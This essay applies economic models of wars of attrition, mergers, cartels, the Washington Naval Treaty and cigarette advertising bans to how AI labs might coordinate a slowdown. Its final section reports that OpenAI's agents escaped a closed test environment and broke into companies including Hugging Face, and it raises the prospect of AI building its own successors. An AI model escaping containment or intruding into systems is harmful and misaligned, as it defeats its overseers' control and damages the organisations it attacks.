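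Takahashi compares the estimated closing dates with those that would have maximised the cinemas' joint profits. Competition delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years. But uncertainty about rivals' costs, the reason firms accept losses in this model, accounts for only 3.7% of the delay, or about five weeks. For the rest of the delay, staying open was still more profitable for owners than closing, even though their competitors would have gained more from a closure than the owners would have lost. This part of the delay would have disappeared if cinemas had been able to pay each other to close.

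The five-week delay depends heavily on falling demand, which made waiting more expensive each year and reduced the prize for the survivor. When Takahashi holds demand constant in a simulation, uncertainty delays exits by just over a year on average, and by 22 months in markets with two cinemas. This supports the prediction that contests last longer when the prize does not shrink. The cinema data cannot show whether a growing market would prolong contests further or end the losses by making every company profitable.

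Takahashi also had no accounts showing which cinemas were losing money, and inferred their costs from their closing dates using a model that assumes the cinema with the best alternative always leaves first. The study therefore cannot test that prediction, which the laboratory evidence supports.

One pattern in the raw data does look like a war of attrition. In about 74% of markets where at least two cinemas closed, the first two closures came less than two years apart. For markets with two cinemas, the model predicts this clustering because uncertainty delays the first exit but not the second. A sudden fall in local demand would also cluster closures, and Takahashi's estimates allow for this.

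For AI, the split between the two causes of delay is more useful than the length of the delay. Most of the delay came from owners who still profited from staying open, and Anthropic now seems to be in their position. But when a cinema owner closed, only the cinema was lost, and if a competitor stayed open too long, the public had an extra choice of films. If AI companies' delay in slowing down led to a shared disaster, the public would bear much of the harm.

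### Large firms in shrinking industries

Evidence for Ghemawat and Nalebuff's prediction that the largest firm leaves a declining market first is mixed. In *Exit from Declining Industries*, Lieberman (1990) examined 30 chemical products with falling demand. Small plants closed more often, and most of the firms that left were small, which suggests that economies of scale usually outweighed the pressure on large firms to leave first. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. This supports Ghemawat and Nalebuff's later model, in which large firms cut capacity first without leaving.

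The same result appears in weaker form in the steel industry. *Exit Strategies and Plant-Closing Decisions* (Deily 1991) finds that the revenues and costs of individual plants explain much of the pattern of closures, and that firm size may also have had some effect.

Evidence from the chemical and steel industries suggests that if demand for AI fell, small labs would leave and large ones would give up some of their data centres. That would reduce spending without necessarily making anyone safer, because a large lab could cut the computing power it uses to serve customers and keep training new models. The evidence is little help in predicting who would leave while demand is growing. The comparison is also limited because no chemical firm had to worry that a competitor's plant would put the whole industry out of business.

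### Memory chips and state support

Makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, resemble AI labs more closely. They have to keep building expensive factories to stay at the technical frontier, and demand for memory has grown over the long run. Prices still collapse whenever the industry builds too much, and a company that stops investing in a slump is soon selling outdated chips. Wars of attrition can therefore happen even in a growing market.

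Memory chip prices fell sharply from 2007, and the German producer Qimonda ran out of money. The state of Saxony, Infineon (Qimonda's parent company) and Portuguese lenders tried to arrange a rescue but did not complete it before Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Later that year, Japan's government rescued the Japanese producer Elpida with public capital and support for bank loans. Prices then collapsed again, and Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. The American company Micron acquired it in 2013.

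Both companies left when their money ran out, rather than on a date they had chosen. This fits the models in which private budgets decide the contest. State support probably kept Elpida in the market for about two and a half more years, at the expense of every other producer. A government that considered an AI lab strategically important could do the same, and rivals that expected this would have less reason to wait for the lab to fail.

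Two bankruptcies cannot show how long either company would have lasted under other conditions. A strong yen also raised Elpida's costs relative to those of its foreign competitors. Memory makers feared being ruined by competition, which each could hope to avoid by outlasting the others. They faced no common danger that would have given them a reason to stop together.

Qimonda's main plant in Dresden stopped production within months, but Micron kept Elpida's plant in Hiroshima running and invested in it. If a competitor similarly took over a failing AI lab's researchers and computing power, there would be one fewer lab, but frontier development might not slow down.

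## Ending the contest by buyout or merger

Micron took over Elpida only after Elpida had run out of money. Rivals can also settle earlier if one pays the other to leave. A small extension of the formula for how long contests last illustrates how large the payment would have to be, but this extension is not a published result.

Without a payment, winning is better than losing by V + X, the prize plus the exit loss. If the survivor pays the leaver T, the survivor ends up with V − T and the leaver with T − X. The payment narrows the gap from both sides, to V + X − 2T, and a smaller gap means a shorter contest. If each lab spends $10 billion a year competing for a $100 billion prize, the average contest lasts this long:

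| Payment to the leaver | Exit loss of $50 billion | Exit loss of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| $50 billion | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| $75 billion | No contest | 17.5 years |

Until T reaches (V + X)/2, each lab would rather be the buyer than the seller, so both keep waiting even though both want a deal. With a $50 billion exit loss, the two roles are equally attractive at a payment of $75 billion, which leaves each lab $25 billion ahead. With a $400 billion exit loss, the equalizing payment is $250 billion, two and a half times the prize. The prize can cover the equalizing payment only if X is no larger than V. Labs that expect leaving to ruin them are therefore the hardest to buy out, although they also have the most to gain from a deal. With a $400 billion exit loss, a deal at the equalizing payment would leave each lab $150 billion worse off, compared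 with $400 billion on average if they fight.

A lab can use its shares to pay for a deal that the prize alone wouldn't cover. Suppose each lab is worth $400 billion and would lose all of it by leaving. The survivor would be worth $500 billion once it had the prize, so half of its shares would be worth the $250 billion required. Paying in shares also helps when both labs are short of cash.

Shares also help when the rivals disagree about the size of the prize. If the buyer expects it to be worth $50 billion and the seller expects $200 billion, they will struggle to agree on a cash price, but whoever owns half the shares gets half of whatever the prize turns out to be. A seller that holds shares still loses if the survivor causes a disaster, so it has a reason to want the survivor to be careful. The rivals still have to agree on how to divide the shares and who will run the company.

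### Sky and British Satellite Broadcasting

Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting to British homes in February 1989. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), a consortium of media companies, followed in spring 1990 with a dish that could not receive Sky. Together they had invested $2.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (1991). By late 1990 they were losing a combined £11 million a week, according to The Media Leader's *BSkyB* (1991).

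Holden's (1998) thesis on British satellite television describes how close both sides were to running out of money. Murdoch's News Corporation could not repay most of a A$750 million loan, and its share price more than halved in 1990. BSB was struggling to arrange its next round of funding. A New York broker who thought the contest ridiculous had brought the two sides together at a dinner in July, but serious talks began only in the autumn, as Murdoch's position worsened. BSB's shareholders negotiated without telling the company's managers.

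Sky and BSB agreed on a 50–50 merger in which Sky's side would get 80% of the first £400 million in profits. They would then share profits equally for twelve years, after which BSB's shareholders would get 80% of the next £400 million. At an interest rate of 10%, BSB's £320 million would be worth only about £100 million at the time Sky received the same amount. Murdoch still resented giving up half the business and considered pulling out the day before the announcement, but his banks insisted on the deal.

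The merger ended the losses from competing. A year later the new company, BSkyB, was losing about £1.5 million a week. It had what The Media Leader called a "virtual monopoly" of British subscription television, but also debts of more than £1.3 billion. Sky's managers took charge, and nearly all of BSB's senior managers were gone within weeks. Holden concludes that the deal was more a takeover than a merger, and that without it Sky might well have collapsed first. Murdoch probably accepted an equal split because he could not count on outlasting BSB.

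### Sirius and XM

The strategy scholar Rita McGrath called the contest between America's two satellite radio companies, Sirius and XM, a war of attrition and compared it to the one between Sky and BSB. In 2006 Sirius lost $1.1 billion on revenue of $637 million (Satellite Today's *Sirius Sees Record Revenues In 2006 As Losses Reach $1.1 Billion* (2007)), and XM lost $719 million (Satellite Today (2007), published a day earlier). By then the two had lost a combined $6 billion.

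In February 2007 Sirius Satellite Radio and XM announced an all-share merger that would give each company's shareholders half of the combined company. XM's chairman would be its chairman and Sirius's chief executive would run it. On a call with investors, which Sirius filed with regulators, the two men said the savings from merging were worth at least as much as either company's market value. They expected to complete the merger by the end of the year.

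Regulators took longer to act. The Federal Communications Commission had prohibited such a merger when it licensed the companies in 1997, according to AP (2008), and the Justice Department investigated for 13 months. The Department of Justice (2008) cleared the deal partly because subscribers rarely switched between the services. Each company's radios worked only with its own signal, and the companies had already split the carmakers between them under long contracts. AI labs could not easily use this argument, since many of their customers can switch models in an afternoon.

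The merger stopped the two companies from outspending each other, but their debts remained. In February 2009, on the day $172 million of its notes came due, the merged company, Sirius XM, agreed to borrow up to $530 million from Liberty Media. The first loan carried 15% interest, and Liberty would receive preferred stock convertible into 40% of the company, according to Liberty Media (2009). Three years later, Sirius XM was asking regulators to stop Liberty from taking control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SiriusXM fights Liberty Media takeover move* (2012). Merged AI labs could have a similar problem, because they would still owe money on their computing contracts.

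### Uber and Didi

In 2016 Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China, and its larger rival Didi was spending at least as much. Didi had just raised $7.3 billion, so Uber had little hope of outlasting it. Cendrowski (2016), in *Uber Had No Way Out of China Except Through a Merger*, reports that when the two businesses merged, investors in Uber's Chinese business received 20% of the combined company, which by some estimates controlled more than 95% of the market. Didi also invested $1 billion in Uber.

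The deal gave Uber a larger share of the economic benefits than of control. Uber itself received only 5.89% of the combined company, but with preferred rights to 17.7% of the economic benefits, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Didi Acquires Uber China, Why Uber China Was Doomed*. At the end of 2018 Uber valued its stake at nearly $8 billion (Yang, 2019, *Didi’s Valuation Hits the Skids*), or about eight years of its losses in China. Payment in shares is risky, however. Shen (2021), in *In DiDi IPO, a one-time rival Uber stands to gain*, named Uber as a likely beneficiary of Didi's stock market listing, but Uber (2021) recorded an unrealised loss of $3.2 billion on the stake in the third quarter of that year.

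Uber could accept these terms because it was leaving one country and kept its business elsewhere. A conglomerate that gave up frontier AI would be in a similar position. An independent lab would be closer to BSB, which had no other business.

### Paying competitors to close

Besides merging, companies can jointly pay competitors to close, as Irish beef processors tried to do in 2002. A study for the government and the industry had recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those that stayed compensating those that left. The ten largest, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry this out.

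The plan was to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. Each company that stayed would pay €2 per animal up to its usual volume and €11 for each one above that. If the remaining companies took over all the leavers' cattle, the higher rate alone would raise €4.6 million a year. In return, the leavers would put their plants out of use, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete in Ireland for two.

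In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, so the Irish authorities did not need to prove that it had done harm. The companies' wish to rescue a struggling industry made no difference at this stage. European law requires each company to decide its policy independently, and without the plan these companies would have had to compete harder or merge. The court also objected that the €11 levy would discourage the remaining companies from growing. The restrictions on the closed plants would keep newcomers out, because building a new plant costs much more than taking over an old one.

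But the payments were worth making only because of those restrictions. If a newcomer could have bought a closed plant cheaply, the remaining companies would have paid to remove one competitor and got another. A buyout of an AI lab would have the same problem if the lab's computing power went to a new competitor, so the buyers would want a similar restriction.

Good intentions can still count under a separate exemption for agreements that bring wider benefits and give consumers a fair share of them. BIDS claimed this exemption but withdrew the claim in 2011, before the Irish High Court ruled on it, according to the competition regulator CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*. AI labs that jointly paid a rival to stop could argue that the benefit was safety, but they would have no ruling from the beef case to rely on. A merger of two labs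 would at least go through ordinary merger review.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI once promised to leave the race without being paid if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. In its charter, first published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI committed to stop competing with such a project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of how it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

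It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, but the old charter still seemed to be on OpenAI's website in June. Even without the charter, OpenAI's directors may be able to have the company step aside. When California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). If the directors treated stepping aside as a safety decision, they would not have to weigh the shareholders' losses.

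There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause, and the wording makes it easy to avoid. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. The clause also applies only if the rival gets close first, so in a tight race OpenAI can always say that it is just as close. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it with a focus on safety and it has overtaken OpenAI on revenue, though higher revenue does not prove that a lab is nearer to AGI.

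OpenAI would also give up far more by keeping the promise now than it would have in 2018, when it was a non-profit research lab with few customers to lose. By 2026 it was preparing to list its shares. In the arithmetic above, X has grown enormously, while T is still zero because the charter offers OpenAI no compensation for giving up its place in the race.

Sam Altman has also expressed a view that is hard to reconcile with the clause. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If every other lab stepped aside for the leader, the leader would have the ring.

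OpenAI probably came closest to such a deal in November 2023. Its board had just dismissed Altman, and according to press reports it approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days.

A similar promise would be more credible if an outside body decided whether the trigger had been met and the labs fixed the payment in advance. Two evenly matched labs that don't yet know which of them will be ahead should find it easier to agree on a payment of (V + X)/2, because each is as likely to receive the money as to pay it. That moment may already have passed for some pairs of labs.

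### Labs that larger companies absorbed

Inflection is probably the clearest case of a lab that left the frontier and was paid for it. The start-up raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a modest gain, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Nearly everyone involved therefore lost little by exiting, apart from the chance at the prize.

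SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. xAI's researchers kept developing its Grok models, so the deal was not an exit. Because Musk controlled both companies, the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. But xAI's investors did exchange their stake in a lab with heavy losses for part of a larger business. SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, so an AI company's data centres can be valuable to its competitors.

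These cases are evidence against the idea that losing independence ruins a lab's staff and investors. They are less reassuring for the largest labs. Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading was about 2,700 times what Microsoft paid for Inflection. Very few companies could acquire a lab that size, even by issuing shares, and several of them are its rivals.

It is also unclear whether either deal slowed development, since Microsoft used its new team to build its own models. Even if one lab really did exit, the others would keep racing, and in Gan's model two competing labs are still far more dangerous than labs under a common rule. A single owner of all the labs would have a reason to go as slowly as that rule requires, but would also have more power than most governments would tolerate.

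### Why deals fail or do not last

Paying in shares reduces disputes about the prize, but the two companies still have to agree on their relative value. That can change quickly, as Anthropic's value did on its first day of trading. Sirius and XM fixed their exchange ratio at 4.6 Sirius shares for each XM share, then waited more than a year for approval. If two AI labs did the same, one could easily decide during the wait that it was giving away too much.

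Control is probably harder to settle than price. BSB's shareholders held half of the merged company, but Sky's managers ran it. A lab whose leaders care mainly about safety would want to know who could overrule them after a merger, and a buyer's promises on this may not last. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google after it bought the lab in 2014, and did not get it. If each lab's leaders think the other's are reckless, both may refuse to sell at any price.

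Buying a lab also doesn't stop its employees from leaving. BIDS could shut a beef plant and keep the land idle for five years, but an AI lab's most important assets are its people, who can resign. California, where most of the large labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought, then co-founded Inflection, and now runs AI at Microsoft. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A merger that upset either lab's researchers could produce a new competitor within months, and investors would probably be eager to fund it.

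Even a deal that keeps everyone in place makes the market more attractive to newcomers. In early 2015, China's two leading taxi apps merged to form Didi, the company that fought Uber. After the second merger, in 2016, less than two years passed before a new competitor challenged Didi. The delivery company Meituan entered Shanghai in March 2018, having charged drivers 8% in an earlier trial where Didi charged 20%. Didi brought back subsidies for drivers in seven cities (Mo, *Meituan-Dianping’s Car-Hailing Service Hits Shanghai’s Streets*, 2018). A month later, Meituan claimed a third of the Shanghai market (Caixin Global, *Didi’s China Dominance Hits the Skids*, 2018).

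Meituan entered to win customers, but some newcomers might enter in the hope of being bought. If a start-up could reach the frontier for $5 billion and had a one in ten chance of a $75 billion buyout, entering would be worthwhile even if it never expected to sell anything. Each buyout would also make the next one look more likely. BSkyB faced less risk of such entry because it had long-term deals with most of the Hollywood studios, and satellite radio companies faced less because newcomers needed scarce licences. Frontier AI developers need no such licence, so the main barrier to entry is the cost of computing power. That cost is high, but it did not stop Inflection, which was two years old when Microsoft hired its team.

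## Past agreements to limit output, warships and advertising

Rivals can also all stay in the market and agree to limit what they do there, as AI labs would under a capability cap. Companies have made many such agreements about prices and output. Five governments agreed to limit battleships in 1922, and the US Congress imposed a similar limit on cigarette advertisers in 1971.

### How long cartels last

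A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices, restrict output or divide up customers. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that cartels lasted an average of 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample. Many economists had expected them to collapse quickly, because each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Durations varied widely, with many cartels breaking up within a year and a few lasting for decades.

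Later data show the same pattern. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covered international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. *Are Cartels Forever?* (Polemis, 2024) covered a more recent international sample, and *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) covered every cartel that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022.

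| Sample | Number of cartels | Mean duration | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years | 7 years |
| International, 2012–2021 | 180 | 6.2 years | 5 years |
| Brazil, 1999–2022 | 120 | 4 years | 1 year |

All three samples contain only discovered cartels, which might last longer or shorter than the rest. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) models how cartels form, collapse and are discovered, and concludes that the resulting bias is modest. It estimates that a cartel has, on average, a 17% chance of collapsing or being discovered each year. If every cartel faced that chance every year, about 39% would last more than five years and 16% more than ten.

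Cartels seem to last longer where they are legal. Finland allowed them until the early 1990s and kept a public register. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) found at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of 193 Finnish manufacturing industries, and estimates that nearly all had one by the end of the 1980s. Cartels usually continued once formed, although members very rarely went to court and mostly had to police each other. An AI agreement that governments permitted might therefore outlast the averages in the table, even without a court to enforce it.

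Cartel members earn more as soon as prices rise, but labs under a capability cap might earn less, and the main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would never appear in their accounts. How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of how well it works, because some cartels kept meeting for years without much effect on prices.

### Why cartels end

Cheating ended few of the cartels that historians have studied closely, although it is the danger that economic theory emphasises. Levenstein and Suslow collected case studies of 19 industries, with 50 separate periods of cooperation. New competitors ended just over a third of these periods. Disagreements among members, usually about how to divide the market when conditions changed, ended about a quarter. Wars ended 15%, legal action ended a little over 10%, and cheating ended only three of the 50.

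Cheating appears to be a much more common cause in some older studies, at up to 59%, but those studies count secret cheating and open disagreement together. The case studies are also biased because historians prefer successful cartels, and an industry with rampant cheating might never have had a cartel worth writing about.

In the sample of 81 international cartels, competition authorities ended 49 without any member voluntarily confessing. In another 17 cases, a member reported the cartel in return for leniency. The growth of competitors outside the cartel ended seven, cheating ended six, and the cause of the other two is unknown. The 17 confessions were also partly commercial decisions. For example, the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, which a large producer had refused to join, but not about its cartel in methylglucamine,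 where the two members controlled the whole world market.

Outsiders can undo an agreement quickly. While the leading producers of vitamin B6 were fixing prices, Chinese manufacturers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. A slowdown among leading AI labs would give outsiders a similar chance to catch up.

Members' finances also matter. A cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up in a given year, for reasons other than an outside investigation, when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A company that may not survive the year has little reason to protect profits it would earn later. Levenstein and Suslow also studied more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. These findings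 are another reason to expect OpenAI to be a less dependable partner in a slowdown than Anthropic or Google.

Few cartels ended through cheating, but that is only mildly reassuring for AI. If a company secretly sells more vitamin B6 than agreed, its competitors can win back the customers they lose, but a lab that secretly trained a model capable of building its own successors might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, so even rare cheating could ruin an AI agreement.

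### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large numbers of new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to stop. The official British text, from the FCDO (1924), required the five powers to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the final limits on each fleet's total capital ship tonnage:

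| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years. Replacements after that could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse without a treaty. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. These concessions compensated Japan for accepting a lower limit, much as a cartel might compensate a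 member with a small quota.

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started and finished a ship and how large it was, and a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch. Governments could easily count each other's ships but not weigh them. In 1936, after more than four years in service, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over its legal weight.

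### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's withdrawal

Competition moved to the ships that the treaty did not count. Other surface warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons each, according to the treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand, but a country could build as many cruisers as it liked. The maximum soon became the normal size. This hurt Britain, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, because it wanted about 70 cruisers to patrol its empire and could not afford that many large ones. Britain tried to lower the size limit at conferences in 1927 and 1930. The treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that those under 10,000 tons did not count towards the limit. Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to take advantage of this.

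A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed some of the gaps. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five powers agreed not to start replacement battleships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships.

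By then many Japanese officers had come to see the treaties as a way of keeping Japan weak. They had wanted 70% of the American tonnage in 1922, and their influence grew after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which required two years' notice, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan's leaders had changed their minds about what the country needed, and no adjustment the Americans would accept was enough for them. There is little sign that the discovery of a breach caused the withdrawal.

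In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit new battleships to 14-inch guns. The agreement's text, at the National Library of New Zealand, allowed larger guns if any of the Washington signatories stayed out. Japan did stay out, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Japan was meanwhile planning battleships with 18-inch guns, and it hid the guns' true size from its rivals for years.

The treaty system failed to prevent war in the Pacific, but it limited battleships rather well. Apart from two ships that Britain was allowed to build, the three largest navies started no new battleships for about 14 years, which is longer than most cartels last. Some of that restraint would probably have happened anyway, because many members of the US Congress did not want to pay for the ships already planned.

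The value of the extra years depends on what the navies did with them. The navies saved a great deal of money, but they also developed naval aviation, and by the 1940s the aircraft carrier had replaced the battleship as the most important warship. Most people who want an AI agreement would consider it a huge success if it gave safety researchers 14 more years. It would achieve much less if labs used those years to develop powerful methods that the agreement did not cover.

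The notice period is worth copying, because Japan's rivals knew two years in advance that the limits would end and did not have to guess whether it had left. But two years was too short to build a battleship, whereas a lab could train several generations of models in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need to keep its limits in force during the notice period and verify that a departing lab was observing them.

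### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In the late 1960s, six companies made nearly all the cigarettes sold in the United States. Much of their advertising was meant to win smokers from each other, so a company that cut back alone risked losing customers, while all six could save money by cutting back together. In 1969 the industry offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked Congress for protection from competition law so that the companies could do so jointly. Congress instead banned the advertisements from 2 January 1971.

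The ban was easy to enforce, since anyone with a television could see a breach. Spending fell sharply but soon recovered. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the companies spent $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970, about 60% of it on television and radio, and $252 million in 1971, a drop of 30%. By 1975 the total was $491 million, roughly the 1970 level after inflation, and by 1980 it was $1.2 billion. The companies spent the money on magazines, newspapers, billboards and promotions. R.J. Reynolds, for example, began sponsoring stock-car racing, which helped put the Winston name back on television.

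Cigarette companies probably gained from the ban on broadcast advertising, at least at first. If sales had stayed the same, the lower spending would have added $109 million to their pre-tax profits in 1971. Sales per adult rose by about 4% between 1970 and 1973, after falling for several years. One likely reason is that the ban also removed most anti-smoking messages from the air. Since 1967, regulators had required broadcasters to carry these messages free to balance the cigarette advertisements. It is hard to say how much of the industry's gain came from ending a wasteful advertising contest and how much from the loss of anti-smoking messages.

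Market shares still shifted after the ban on television cigarette advertising. Philip Morris grew from about 17% of the market in 1970 to about 31% in 1980, mostly because of Marlboro, which television had already made famous. No large new manufacturer appeared. The loss of television may have made it harder to launch a brand, but new companies had rarely entered the industry before the ban either.

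All six companies were still selling cigarettes 20 years later. This fits the basic war of attrition model, in which competition lasts longer when it costs less. In the earlier example with a $400 billion exit loss, cutting each lab's yearly cost from $10 billion to $7 billion would lengthen the average contest from 25 years to about 36. A limit on spending could therefore keep more AI labs in business. That would make the labs more willing to accept the limit, but it could also increase the danger if each additional lab adds risk.

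### Which of these conditions AI labs meet

AI labs would find it harder to check each other's compliance than battleship builders or cigarette advertisers did. About 80% of the 81 international cartels exchanged sales or production figures, and some hired outside firms to collect them. Labs could do the same, but outsiders may not have seen their most capable models. Data centres are easier to observe than models, so a limit on computing power would be more like a limit on battleships than a limit on capability would.

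The number of leading labs is small, as it was with the five navies and six cigarette companies, but this may matter less than it seems. The 81 cartels had between two and 35 members, and Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no clear effect on how long a cartel lasted. Polemis found that larger cartels broke up sooner only among the shortest-lived ones. Most of the 81 were in industries where a few companies dominated, so the data provide little evidence about agreements among hundreds of equals. But they suggest that a slowdown with eight labs could last as long as one with three, and that it would be a mistake to leave out a strong competitor to keep the group small.

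An AI slowdown would be most vulnerable to substitution. Navies switched to cruisers, and cigarette companies to magazine advertising, within a few years. A lab that could not train a larger model could still improve its training data, run existing models longer on each problem, or have many of them work together. Some of these substitutes might be safer than larger models, which would make the shift welcome, but others might produce the same dangerous abilities. Negotiators can extend a limit to substitutes later, as they did in the London treaty, but that took eight years.

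Labs have no established way to deal with small breaches. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible slowdowns, the threat to race forever after any breach holds an agreement together. Real cartels seldom punish breaches so harshly. If a member of the citric acid cartel sold more than its quota, the following year it had to buy from members that had sold less than theirs. Cartels with a compensation scheme of this kind were about 86% less likely to break up in a given year, again leaving aside outside investigations. Those that punished cheats, for instance with a price war, were about four times as likely to break up. Punishment may be more a symptom of trouble than a cause of it, and members who already trust each other probably find compensation easier to arrange. Still, a lab that exceeded its limit could give computing time to the others or delay its next training run, and either would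 be much safer than restarting the race.

Rivals must also be able to punish a violation when it happens. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical had an agreement with German bromine producers, who could retaliate by exporting to Dow's markets. When the war cut off German exports, Dow began selling in the regions reserved for the Germans. A lab that was about to close the loop might likewise conclude that its rivals would soon be unable to punish it.

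Finally, the labs' leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is and how soon it will become more dangerous, and a lab that expects to take the lead has less reason to accept a limit based on today's positions. Cartels dealt with changing conditions by meeting often. American sugar refiners met weekly in the late 1920s and 1930s to settle cases that their agreement had not foreseen. Many cartels also needed several attempts to reach a lasting agreement. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade without much success before forming a cartel in 1894, and only the one they formed in 1906 lasted for 50 years. AI labs could learn from failed agreements too, if the failures came early, when a broken agreement would still cost them revenue rather than cause a disaster.

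## What AI companies did about slowing down in 2026

AI labs had no agreement to slow down together in 2026, but their leaders began asking for one. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work for days or weeks at a time.

### From a pause to pacing

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call openly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors. In July OpenAI said its agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

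The same month, employees of leading AI companies began signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signers asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, because "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so the petition was not simply staff opposing their managers.

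OpenAI's chief scientist made a stronger statement on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

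In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that labs in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

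Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. Altman endorsed it at lunchtime, and Hassabis endorsed it in the evening but said the details needed work. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they bind) or an election stunt.

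Altman partly accepted the challenge. He said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

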